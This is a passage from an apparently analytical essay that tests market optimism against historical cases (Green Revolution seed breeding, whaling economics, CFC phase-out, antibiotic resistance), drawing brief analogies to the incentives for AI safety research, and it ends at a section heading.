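When Ehrlich dismissed any crash programme that might start in 1968, the successful one was already 25 years old and farmers were planting its seeds. The Rockefeller Foundation began it in 1943 as a wheat programme in Mexico, which Borlaug came to lead. Its breeders started using semi-dwarf plants in 1953, and Borlaug took semi-dwarf wheat seed to India in 1963. India released two varieties in 1965, Pakistan released its own at about the same time, and by 1970 South Asian farmers had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. For rice, the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in 1960, which later also drew money from national aid agencies. In its early years IRRI's breeders made more than 2,500 crosses a year, while India's national rice programme made a few dozen. IRRI crossed its first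 high-yielding varieties in 1962 and sent seed to national programmes from 1965.

Private companies did very little of this breeding. Evenson and Gollin counted more than 8,000 releases of modern varieties of eleven food crops between 1965 and 1998. Private firms bred fewer than 5 percent of them, all in hybrid maize, sorghum and millet. Hybrid seed loses much of its advantage when a farmer replants it, so the farmer has to buy more every year. Wheat and rice keep their qualities from one generation to the next, so a farmer could buy one bag of the new seed, save part of the harvest for planting and sell some to the neighbours, as many did. A company that had spent ten years breeding the variety would have sold very little of it. Improved wheat was close to a public good, with the same gap between social value and private reward that critics see in AI safety research.

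The donors had other motives, which Gollin and colleagues describe as a mixture of humanitarian concern and Cold War strategy. American officials feared that rural poverty in Asia and Latin America would lead to revolution. If anything, the donors concentrated on countries that seemed at risk of famine and political crisis, whether or not these had the best prospects for growth.

Developing high-yielding crops took prior research as well as need and money. High-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and maize came first, in 1965 and 1966, largely because breeders in Japan, North America and Europe had already worked on these crops for decades. Sorghum, millet and cassava, which feed much of Africa, had no such history, and their first high-yielding varieties appeared only between 1982 and 1984. Research programmes tried to save time by introducing Asian and Latin American varieties to Africa,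 but few farmers there adopted them. Inventors in Popp's study of energy patents also depended on both existing knowledge and the size of the reward.

### How much difference the seeds made

Evenson and Gollin used a model of world food markets, covering 18 commodities and 37 countries or groups of countries, to estimate what 1999 would have looked like if plant breeding had brought developing countries no gains since 1965. In the model, food crops cost 35 to 66 percent more than they actually did. The upper figure applies if farmers also lose a quarter of their other productivity gains. The share of young children who are malnourished is 6 to 8 percentage points higher in developing countries as a whole and 12 to 15 points higher in South Asia.

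This would have been a terrible loss, but far smaller than Ehrlich predicted, and the reason supports the cornucopian side. When food prices rise in the model, farmers in rich countries grow and export more, and farmers in poor countries cultivate more land. These market responses make up part of the shortfall even without new seeds. Evenson and Gollin acknowledge that the responses are limited because poor countries can import only what they can pay for.

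The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a critic of the Green Revolution, cites researchers who doubt that India would have starved without it. They argue that the new seeds mainly replaced cheap American wheat with Indian wheat. That may be right about the late 1960s, when the United States was shipping India large amounts of grain, but it is less convincing for the next half century, when India's population grew more than two-and-a-half-fold.

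Gollin and colleagues estimated the effect of high-yielding varieties from actual harvests in 90 developing countries. Within each country and year, they compared crops that already had such varieties with crops that did not, so that a drought or a new road would affect both groups. Yields in the two groups had followed the same trend before the varieties were released. Ten years after a release, the improved crop's yield was on average 9 percent higher relative to the others, and after forty years it was 75 percent higher.

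They then compared how incomes and populations developed in countries that benefited from the new varieties at different times. A country that grew mostly rice and wheat before 1965 benefited early, while one that grew cassava had to wait, through no choice of its own. They find that the new varieties had raised food-crop yields by 44 percent by 2010, before counting any shift of land and labour towards the better crops. A ten-year delay would have cut income per person in the developing world in 2010 by 17 percent. Without the Green Revolution, incomes might have been only half as high, but they are wary of that figure because somebody would probably have made the same breakthroughs later.

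These two estimates are not fully independent. CGIAR, the network of public research centres that includes IRRI, commissioned the first, and Gollin served on CGIAR's impact panel while writing early drafts of the second. But evidence on infant deaths is consistent with them. Medical Xpress' *Green revolution saved over 100 million infant lives in developing world* (2020) reports on a University of California San Diego study of more than 600,000 children in 37 countries. The researchers found that modern varieties reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, with larger reductions for boys and poor households.

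Not all farmers benefited. In *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, Evenson and Gollin (2003) found that consumers generally gained from cheaper food, but farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than their prices. Farmers whose crops breeders had not yet improved could face lower prices while their costs stayed the same.

### What prices explain

The economists Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan make the best case for a cornucopian reading. They argue that induced innovation happens in public research as well as in private firms. Their paper *Factor Prices and Technical Change in Agricultural Development* applies this idea to Japan and the United States from 1880 to 1960. Japan had little land, and its innovations were mainly biological, such as better plants, while American farmers had plenty of land but few workers and relied more on machines.

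In tropical Asia, the important change was cheaper fertiliser, which manufacturers in rich countries had learned to produce at lower cost. Population growth was also making land scarcer. Fertiliser was of limited use on plants that fell over, so as its price dropped, plants that could stay upright became more valuable. On this theory, somebody develops such a variety once its value exceeds the cost of the research.

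Hayami and Ruttan test the idea by measuring how many tonnes of rice a farmer had to sell to buy one tonne of nitrogen, the main nutrient in fertiliser. Yields are in tonnes per hectare.

| Country | Nitrogen cost, 1955–57 | 1963–65 | 1975–77 | Rice yield, 1955–57 | 1963–65 | 1975–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Philippines | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
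| Thailand | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Japan | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Before 1965 nitrogen became much cheaper in all four countries, but yields rose only slightly. By 1965 it cost Indian farmers far less than it had cost Japanese farmers in 1903–07, when a tonne of nitrogen was worth 7.7 tonnes of rice. Yet the Japanese farmers had harvested about twice as much per hectare. After 1965 yields rose faster in India and the Philippines, although nitrogen was hardly cheaper in India and had become more expensive in the Philippines.

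Hayami and Ruttan interpret this as a delay. The price had made better seeds worth having, but these countries lacked the research stations to breed them. This is plausible, although the table would look much the same if the donors had ignored prices and acted only out of fear of famine. Tests of the theory on American farming have also produced conflicting results.

*Market Price Response of World Rice Research* (Hayami, Kikuchi and Morooka, 1989) provides more direct evidence. It compares the number of publications on rice research worldwide each year from 1951 to 1986 with the export price of Thai rice, adjusted for the price of manufactured goods. A price rise of 10 percent eventually increased the number of publications by 3.6 percent in one statistical model and by about 7 percent in another. Publications grew by 10.3 percent a year between 1969 and 1978, a period that includes the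 food crisis of 1973–75, and by only 2.4 percent a year from then until 1986, as rice became cheap.

So public research seems to follow prices, which Hayami and colleagues considered a danger. A government that funds research after a bad harvest and cuts it during a glut may have nothing ready for the next shortage. Copper companies made a similar mistake when they planned mines around the current price.

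The same price series fits poorly with the cornucopian account of how the Green Revolution started. The real price of Thai rice fell from $606 a tonne in 1950 to $436, its lowest level of the decade, in 1960, the year the foundations created IRRI. An international assessment of agriculture on the website Weltagrarbericht gives a different account, in which rising food prices in Asia led governments to invest in research that private firms did not attempt. Local prices may well have risen while the export price fell, but a donor who looked only at the world market would have concluded that rice was getting cheaper.

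Prices probably did more to spread the seeds than to create them. A severe drought in India pushed the real export price to $656 by 1967, making a larger harvest worth more just as the new varieties became available. Governments shaped these incentives too. In 1965 India set up one agency to recommend guaranteed grain prices and another to buy grain from farmers, so a farmer who had borrowed money for fertiliser could be more confident of selling a bigger crop. Public money also paid for many of the canals that the new seeds needed.

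Ehrlich's forecast failed because of innovation, but the price signal only partly explains that innovation. Hayami and Ruttan largely accept this themselves, writing that most Asian farms were too small to recover the cost of research, so innovation depended on "a social decision to invest in research". Foundations and governments made that decision without expecting to earn the money back.

### Why people had fewer children

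Ehrlich's forecast was also about population growth, which has since slowed sharply. Women had about five children each in the late 1960s and have little more than two today. *Human population growth and the demographic transition* (Bongaarts, 2009) describes this drop alongside a rise in life expectancy. The drop in births per woman came too late to have prevented a famine in the 1970s, because decades of high birth rates had left a young population, and a large generation of young adults has many babies even if each couple has few.

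Gollin and colleagues find that the Green Revolution reduced births, whereas Malthus would have expected better harvests to increase them. The new crop varieties also reduced deaths among infants and adults, but by less. The study estimates that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, the developing world would have had 223 million more people in 2010. Some caution is needed because countries that relied on wheat, rice and maize had faster population growth than others before 1965, but the effect remains when the study corrects for this.

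Parents tend to have fewer children once they expect them all to survive. Women who stay in school longer usually marry later and have more opportunity to earn, and contraception lets couples stop at the number they want. These causes of smaller families don't depend on food being scarce. Real food prices fell during the 1980s and 1990s, so births should have risen if expensive food had kept families small.

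The cornucopian argument is about prices that rise because something is running out. An economist might reasonably say that schooling and better jobs also raise the price of a child, counted in the parents' time and lost earnings, but that price rises as people become richer.

### Did the warnings prevent the famine?

The first new seeds came before Ehrlich's book, so the book cannot have prompted them, although people who defend failed forecasts often say that the warning brought about the response. There had been earlier warnings, notably two 1948 books by Fairfield Osborn and William Vogt, but the Mexican wheat programme was older than those books too. Demographers were already criticising the two books at their 1949 meeting, according to *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* (2024).

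General alarm about famine is more likely to have helped with rice. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) notes that the scale of the population boom in developing countries was becoming apparent in the 1950s, and fear of famine was among the reasons donors gave money. Ehrlich's warning was less useful for raising money, because a donor who believed that no crash programme could work had little reason to pay for one.

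Ehrlich's book might still have helped raise money for later research. Donors founded CGIAR in 1971, and rice research grew quickly over the following decade. But food prices also soared in those years, so the book's effect is hard to separate from the effect of prices. Prices may have mattered more, because in the 1980s the growth of research slowed as rice became cheap, even though Ehrlich continued to predict disaster.

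The book had a clearer influence on birth control. *Population decline* says the book motivated a generation of biologists to study how to regulate human fertility. But Ehrlich wanted governments to limit births "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Demsas recounts that Ehrlich favoured pressing India to sterilise men who already had a certain number of children, with the United States supplying helicopters and surgical instruments.

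Others shared such ideas. In 1966, two years before the book, President Lyndon Johnson shipped wheat to India to avert a famine on condition that the country speed up its family planning campaign, as *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* (2004) describes. During India's state of emergency, declared in 1975, officials sterilised about eight million people in a single year. Many were poor men who risked losing wages, licences or housing if they refused. Anger over the sterilisations helped bring down the government in the 1977 election and discredited voluntary family planning for years.

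China began limiting most couples to one child around 1980, after its birth rate had fallen by about half in a decade, partly because of earlier official pressure. Thailand relied on a voluntary programme, and between 1970 and 1990 the number of children per woman fell about as far there as in China.

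## Whales and the ozone layer: harms that no price carried

Shortages of food or copper eventually raise prices, but some harms are never reflected in prices. Suppose one coolant costs $1 a kilogram and slowly does $20 of damage to people around the world, while a harmless coolant costs $3. A buyer who looks only at prices picks the first, saving $2 and causing $20 of damage, because the buyer's own share of that damage is too small to notice. This is a global externality. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, worked this way, and so did whaling, in which every ship left fewer whales for all the others. AI companies would likewise bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe.

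### Did kerosene save the whales?

Optimists often tell the story of whaling as a success. In their account, Americans lit their lamps with whale oil until drillers struck petroleum in Pennsylvania in 1859, and cheap kerosene then saved the remaining whales. Resilience's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020) observes that people who tell this story are usually claiming that new technology will also end today's over-exploitation of nature.

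The part about lamps is largely true, although kerosene arrived late. The best lamp oil came from sperm whales and was a luxury. Messinger and Trembath, in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, say that lard oil, plant-based fuels and gas made from coal were already replacing it. The sperm whale catch had been falling for about two decades before kerosene lamps spread. Messinger and Trembath link the decline to cheap British coal, after a 75 percent cut in coal tariffs in 1846. Petroleum then quickly replaced the sperm oil still used in lamps, partly because it could use the production and distribution networks that already served other liquid fuels, according to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

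The economist Gernot Wagner gives substitutes less credit. His *Whale blubber and horse manure* notes that whale oil production fell about a decade before the American fleet reached its largest size, which suggests that crews were finding fewer whales despite trying as hard as ever. The Civil War then kept many ships in port, and by 1865 kerosene had taken much of the market. Messinger and Trembath reply that sperm whale numbers had declined only modestly. Whichever cause mattered most, people could still get light.

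*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko 2014) estimates that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. Whalers on sailing ships had killed about 300,000 sperm whales in the previous two centuries. Twentieth-century whalers killed that many in just over sixty years, and as many again in the following decade. By some estimates, whaling reduced the number of sperm whales by two-thirds and the number of blue whales by up to 90 percent.

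Innovation made this possible. Engines let crews chase blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for sailing ships, and explosive harpoons killed them. Factory ships processed the carcasses at sea, so a fleet could stay in Antarctic waters for months. Petroleum had replaced whale oil in lamps, but chemists created a new market by learning to harden whale oil into a solid fat for soap and margarine. Petroleum also came to power the whaling ships. Whaling companies paid for fuel, crew and harpoons, but not for depleting the whale population.

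### Bans or substitutes?

Messinger and Trembath accept that petroleum led to industrial whaling, but they argue that it later saved the whales a second time. The journalist Ed Conway credits the whaling bans, and they reply that substitutes made those bans politically possible. Governments had set up the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 treaty, but the world catch then rose. At a 1971 meeting of the lubricant industry, several chemists reported replacements that matched sperm oil in price and performance, though others thought few could match it fully. The United States protected marine mammals by law in 1972, and in 1982 the Commission agreed to suspend commercial whaling from 1986.

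The order of events is less clear than they suggest. The American government put the sperm whale and seven other large whales on its endangered species list in 1970, which closed the country to imports of their oil, so the chemists who met in 1971 already had a strong reason to look for replacements. A Gulf Oil chemist had patented a treatment for natural and artificial sperm oils in 1939, long before the bans. In 1972 a Chevron researcher wrote that replacing sperm oil depended "more on economic factors than synthetic difficulties". Industry had known roughly what to make for three decades but had little reason to make it while whale oil was cheap.

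Messinger and Trembath are more convincing when they say that a ban is hard to enforce without good substitutes. The Soviet Union belonged to the Commission but cheated. Rocha and colleagues estimate that it caught 534,204 whales and never reported 178,811 of them. According to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*, Soviet fleets killed nearly 18 times the 2,710 humpbacks they declared in the Southern Hemisphere. These state fleets worked to production targets, so the profit motive cannot explain all of the slaughter.

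### When an owner would kill the last whale

Many economists blame over-hunting on nobody owning the whales. A crew that spares a whale only leaves it for the next ship. The Commission's early rules encouraged companies to race each other, because they set one quota for all Antarctic fleets and closed the season once the fleets had filled it. Each company bought faster ships to get its share first. A single owner of all the whales would have no rivals to race, and could let the population recover.

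In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark (1973) showed that ownership might not be enough to protect a species, because living animals can earn less than money in the bank. Suppose a company owns 10,000 whales and makes $10,000 on each one it catches. If the population grows by 3 percent a year, the company can catch 300 whales a year indefinitely and earn $3 million annually. If it kills them all now, it makes $100 million, which at 7 percent interest earns $7 million a year, more than twice as much.

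The number of whales and the profit on each one affect both sides of this comparison equally:

- annual income from the living whales: growth rate × number of whales × profit per whale
- annual income from the money: interest rate × number of whales × profit per whale

Killing all the whales and investing the proceeds earns more than a sustained catch whenever the interest rate is higher than the whale population's growth rate. A higher price for whale oil doesn't change this, because it raises both incomes by the same proportion. Large whales are especially vulnerable because a female typically has one calf every two or three years, so their populations grow slowly.

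The example assumes that the profit per whale never changes. If the owner expects whales to become more valuable as they get rarer, sparing a whale earns the owner that price rise on top of its growth, and in the example a rise of about 4 percent a year would be enough to save it. But lard, vegetable oil and petroleum limited how far the price of whale oil could rise. The substitutes that protected customers also weakened an owner's reason to wait, at least until they became cheap enough to make whaling unprofitable.

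The cost of hunting also affects how many whales survive. Suppose whales sell for $15,000 each, and catching one costs $5,000 when there are 10,000 left and doubles each time the population halves. The cost reaches the selling price at about 3,300 whales, and the hunt stops there. If better ships cut the cost to a tenth, the hunt goes on until about 330 are left. Even that limit may fail when a fleet hunts several species, because a crew that makes its living from fin whales will still shoot a blue whale if it meets one.

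Later work narrowed Clark's result. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, let the benefit per animal vary with the size of the catch, as it would if a large catch lowered the price. Extinction is then profitable only if the initial stock is small. Sinn (1982) found that under another assumption about harvesting, even a very slow-growing species should survive. Owners would probably wipe out fewer species than Clark's simplest case implies, but whether they would spare a particular whale species depends on interest rates and hunting costs, not on its value to everyone else.

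### From spray cans to a hole over Antarctica

CFCs began as a safer refrigerant. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930 engineers at General Motors found that CFCs cooled just as well and were neither toxic nor flammable. Manufacturers later used them to propel hairspray, make foam and clean electronics.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was dangerous. Because CFCs react with so little near the ground, they survive for decades and drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which attacks ozone in two steps:

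Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and starts again, so a single atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so more people would get skin cancer if there were less ozone. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued its first global statement on the danger a year later (WMO, 2025).

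Some companies and customers acted before governments did. American shoppers began buying fewer spray cans, and in 1975 the household products firm S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs from its sprays. The United States banned most CFC sprays from 1978. Replacing CFCs in sprays was fairly easy because butane was a cheap propellant and many products worked just as well with a pump. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no equally cheap alternative, and by the early 1980s growth in these and other uses was pushing world CFC production up again.

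DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a threat to health. It spent several years looking for substitutes and found promising ones, then largely gave up around 1980. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would pay extra for a benefit that went to the whole world. The scientific outlook also became less alarming, as American expert panels cut their estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

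In May 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. The models had left out the clouds that form in the very cold air over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American oceans and atmosphere agency, explains that particles in these clouds make it easier for chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone. The forecasters had been too optimistic, the opposite of the error made by Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*.

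### What producers did once limits were likely

Governments had signed a convention in Vienna two months before the discovery, but it committed them only to research and cooperation. After the discovery, binding limits looked likely. In 1986 DuPont backed an international cap and said it could supply substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

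DuPont still resisted going further. In early March 1988 its chairman told three American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after an international panel had reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Science and reputation played a part, since the law had not changed in those weeks. In 1990 and 1992 governments tightened the treaty to require industrial countries to end production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

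The treaty capped production, which made CFCs scarce in the way that copper is sometimes scarce. The United States added a tax of $1.37 a pound in 1990, which more than doubled the price of the most common types. DuPont raised its research spending severalfold between 1986 and 1988, and by early 1991 it and the British firm ICI were selling HFC-134a, a chlorine-free coolant. Carmakers switched their air conditioners to it over the next few years. Electronics firms, which had called CFCs essential for cleaning circuit boards, turned to water and citrus-based solvents or to soldering methods that needed no cleaning. The switch away from CFCs was faster than the response to the oil shocks, partly because DuPont had found some of the replacement compounds a decade earlier and left them unused.

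HFC-134a is a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC). *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) explains that HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The first round of substitution had therefore replaced one unpriced harm with another. In 2016, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the treaty, agreeing to cut HFCs as well. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that world HFC production peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that companies have since been faster to develop refrigerants that cause less warming.

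### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere takes much longer to respond. According to the latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica are about a third of the way back down from their peak around 2000. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

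The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA attributes the difference to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. It also quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

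Old insulation and landfills still leak CFCs (Axios, *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"*, 2025). The treaty also lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put typical leakage at 3.6 percent of production, compared with 0.5 percent in their reference case. If leakage continues at that rate, it could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

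### The property-rights reply

A defender of markets can accept all of this and still argue that the fault lay with missing property rights, because nobody owned the whales or the ozone layer and so nobody could charge for damaging them. This idea has been influential. Swanson (1994) says in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* that models of over-hunting under open access underlie most policies on extinction.

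The reply has some force for whales. Economists have proposed tradable catch quotas that conservation groups could buy and leave unused. The owner in Clark's example would then have another bidder for the living whale, and might spare it even at 7 percent interest. But living whales are a public good, so someone willing to pay $50 to keep them in the sea can let other donors pay instead.

Private ownership of the ozone layer is much harder to imagine. A person who developed skin cancer in 2010 could not show which factory had made the CFCs, or that the sun would not have caused the cancer even with an intact ozone layer. Liability, the usual legal way of putting a price on harm, works only if the victim can identify who caused it. Governments instead had to agree on a treaty that capped CFC production and created rights to produce within the cap. These were property rights of sorts, and the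 United States let companies trade them.

Once pollution became expensive, private firms found substitutes for uses where they had said none existed, and officials did not have to tell electronics companies how to clean their circuit boards. Simon's account of human ingenuity describes this stage well, but not the years from 1980 to 1986, when DuPont had the science and staff to develop substitutes but no financial reason to do so.

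### Why this law was within reach

CFC production was unusually concentrated. Five companies made CFCs in the United States, and DuPont made about half of the American output. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements at a higher price. A worldwide rule also suited DuPont better than an American one, which would have left the market to European rivals. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a producer could not escape the rule by moving to one of them.

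Even though only five countries hunted whales in the Antarctic around 1960, they failed to agree on limits that would have saved the stocks. Their fleets had nothing to sell in place of whale oil, and a factory ship was worth little without whales.

The ozone hole was also easy to understand and threatened voters in the countries that had to act. Satellite images showed it growing over Antarctica, and many people knew someone with skin cancer. American officials estimated that the treaty would bring the United States trillions of dollars in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, and cost it around $20 billion. On those figures the country would have gained even by acting alone, so it had much less reason to leave the work to others. Poorer countries had less to gain and more to lose, so richer ones set up a fund to pay for their transition. At the November 2026 meeting governments agreed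 on $695 million for the next three years.

Cheating is also harder than it was for Soviet whalers, because the gases mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Enforcement still has gaps. Delegates at the same November meeting discussed an unexplained difference between reported and measured emissions of the greenhouse gas HFC-23, and failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

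Governments also had enough time, though partly by luck. CFC emissions continued throughout the eleven years between the 1974 warning and the discovery of the hole. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, later pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the industry had happened to build its products on bromine, he thought, the world would have faced a severe ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

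## Antibiotic resistance: a hazard that adapts to the remedy

The more people use an antibiotic, a drug that kills bacteria or stops them growing, the less well it works, because the bacteria evolve. By contrast, chlorine did not get better at destroying ozone after DuPont found a replacement for CFCs, and copper doesn't become harder to replace because somebody has replaced it. Engineers usually get better at a substitution with practice. Of the six conditions, passivity is the one that clearly fails for antibiotics, and its failure also reduces the reward for inventing a remedy.

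### How a drug selects for resistance

Bacteria multiply fast, and copying errors alter the genes of a few. An altered gene might keep a drug out of the cell, or produce an enzyme that breaks the drug down. The change gives the bacterium little advantage until somebody takes the drug.

Suppose an infection contains 100 million bacteria, ten of them resistant, and a drug kills all but one in a million of the rest. About 110 bacteria survive, and the resistant share has risen from one in ten million to one in eleven. The immune system often kills the survivors. If it doesn't, they multiply without their former competitors and can spread to other people. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other species on small loops of DNA, so one species can acquire in a single step a defence that evolved in another.

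*Genomic resistance in historical clinical isolates increased in frequency and mobility* looks for this process in bacteria collected from patients over many decades. It compares the share that carried a gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, before and after penicillin entered clinical use in 1943. Some bacteria had resistance genes before then, but the share rose afterwards by significantly more than it would if the dates were randomly shuffled. The same was true of resistance to most other antibiotics.

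Resistance often appears within a few years of a drug's introduction, though the interval varies widely. *Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia* gives four years for penicillin, eight for tetracycline and thirty for vancomycin. These figures depend on which dates are used for the drug's introduction and the first resistance. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* reports that researchers found an *E. coli* strain that could inactivate penicillin in 1940, several years before the drug was widely available. *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development* reports that published timelines often disagree and do not define their dates consistently.

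The speed depends partly on how heavily people use the drug. It also depends on what resistance costs the bacteria, since resistant strains often grow a little more slowly when no drug is present. Suppose the drug kills 5 percent of the susceptible bacteria in a region each week, and resistance slows growth by 2 percent a week. The ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria then grows each week by a factor of

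0.98 / 0.95 = 1.032.

Starting from one in a million, the resistant strain takes nearly six years to reach 1 percent of the population and less than three more to reach half. If doctors prescribe half as much, the factor falls to 0.98 / 0.975 = 1.005, and the strain takes about 52 years to reach half. If the drug kills less than 2 percent a week, the resistant strain dies out. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how prescribing less can keep a drug effective for longer, and how resistance can stay rare for years before it suddenly becomes common.

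### The burden so far

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* provides the latest comprehensive estimates, using 520 million records and statistical models to cover places without data. It estimates that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, which would not have happened if the same infections had responded to treatment. The estimate for all deaths to which a resistant infection contributed is 4.71 million.

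*Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* reports that, in the same data, deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, mainly because of vaccination, infection prevention and better access to care. This is successful adaptation. Prevention also has an advantage over new drugs, because a child who never catches pneumonia needs no antibiotic for it and so doesn't add to the selection for resistance.

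If present trends continue, antibiotic resistance will directly cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050. *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026) gives the total by that year. Like *The Limits to Growth*, this forecast partly leaves out the human response, since it assumes business as usual. But the same study also modelled a steady supply of new drugs against one major group of resistant bacteria, and found that it would prevent about 11 million of the 39 million deaths. Most of the deaths would still occur.

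The current figures may also be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) describes a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries and found that resistance accounted for a much larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than the models had suggested. Surveillance is incomplete. The World Health Organization (WHO) found that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in its 2023 data resisted standard antibiotics, but *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* notes that 48 percent of countries did not report that year.

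Using fewer antibiotics would help only modestly in the near term. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) compares antibiotic use and resistance in 114 countries. It estimates that 10 percent lower use would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, about 3 percent of the 2021 total. Comparisons between countries may not reliably predict what would happen if one country reduced its use. Still, the estimate suggests that lower use would give doctors more time, but that they will also need new drugs.

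### Why a good new drug sells badly

The world badly needs new antibiotics. Resistance directly cost it $835 billion in lost welfare in 2021, according to a study described in IDSA's *Drug-Resistant Infections Linked to $3.5 Trillion in Global Economic Losses in 2021* (2026). If copper users faced losses on that scale, anyone with a substitute would become rich.

Doctors try to use an antibiotic that works against resistant bacteria as little as possible, because each use helps resistance spread. They treat most patients with older, cheaper drugs and keep the new one for infections that nothing else will cure. The UK government's *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* (2025) explains that these restrictions can keep sales so low that companies struggle to recover their investment. Patients who receive the drug also usually need it for only days or weeks, whereas a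 person with high blood pressure may take pills for decades.

A company could try charging more. If it needs $100 million a year to survive and hospitals treat 2,000 patients with its drug, it must charge $50,000 per course of treatment. Some cancer drugs cost more than that, but hospitals are used to cheap antibiotics, and a high price gives them another reason to use an older drug first. At any price per dose, the company also earns more when doctors use the drug freely, which leads bacteria to become resistant to it sooner.

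Most people who benefit from an antibiotic held in reserve never take it. A patient having a hip replaced is safer because the hospital could treat a resistant infection, but pays nothing for that protection if no infection occurs. The reserve is a public good, as improved wheat seed nearly was, and the price per dose reflects only a small part of its value.

Achaogen, a biotechnology company in California, spent 15 years developing antibiotics against CRE, a group of gut bacteria that resist carbapenems, which doctors use for serious infections. CRE can kill up to half of the people they infect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antibiotics Aren’t Profitable Enough for Big Pharma to Make More* (2019). In June 2018, American regulators approved the company's first drug, plazomicin, for complicated urinary tract infections.

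Achaogen's antibiotic plazomicin brought in $800,000 between its launch in July 2018 and the end of that year, as BioCentury's *Achaogen files for bankruptcy amid continued headwinds for antibiotic developers* reports. The company's net loss for 2018 was $186 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019). That is more than $230 for every dollar of plazomicin it sold, although it was also developing other drugs. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, ten months after plazomicin was approved, and then sold its assets.

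In most markets one good product is enough, but doctors need several antibiotics, because bacteria will probably come to resist whichever one they use most. CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* (2019) gives estimated sales for two other new CRE drugs over the year to January 2019: $92.7 million for ceftazidime-avibactam and $7.9 million for meropenem-vaborbactam. New antibiotics were therefore not worthless, and plazomicin did unusually badly, so a defender of the market could say that Achaogen lost to better competitors. But sales that support a single winner give investors little reason to fund the next drug.

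### Paying for drugs that stay on the shelf

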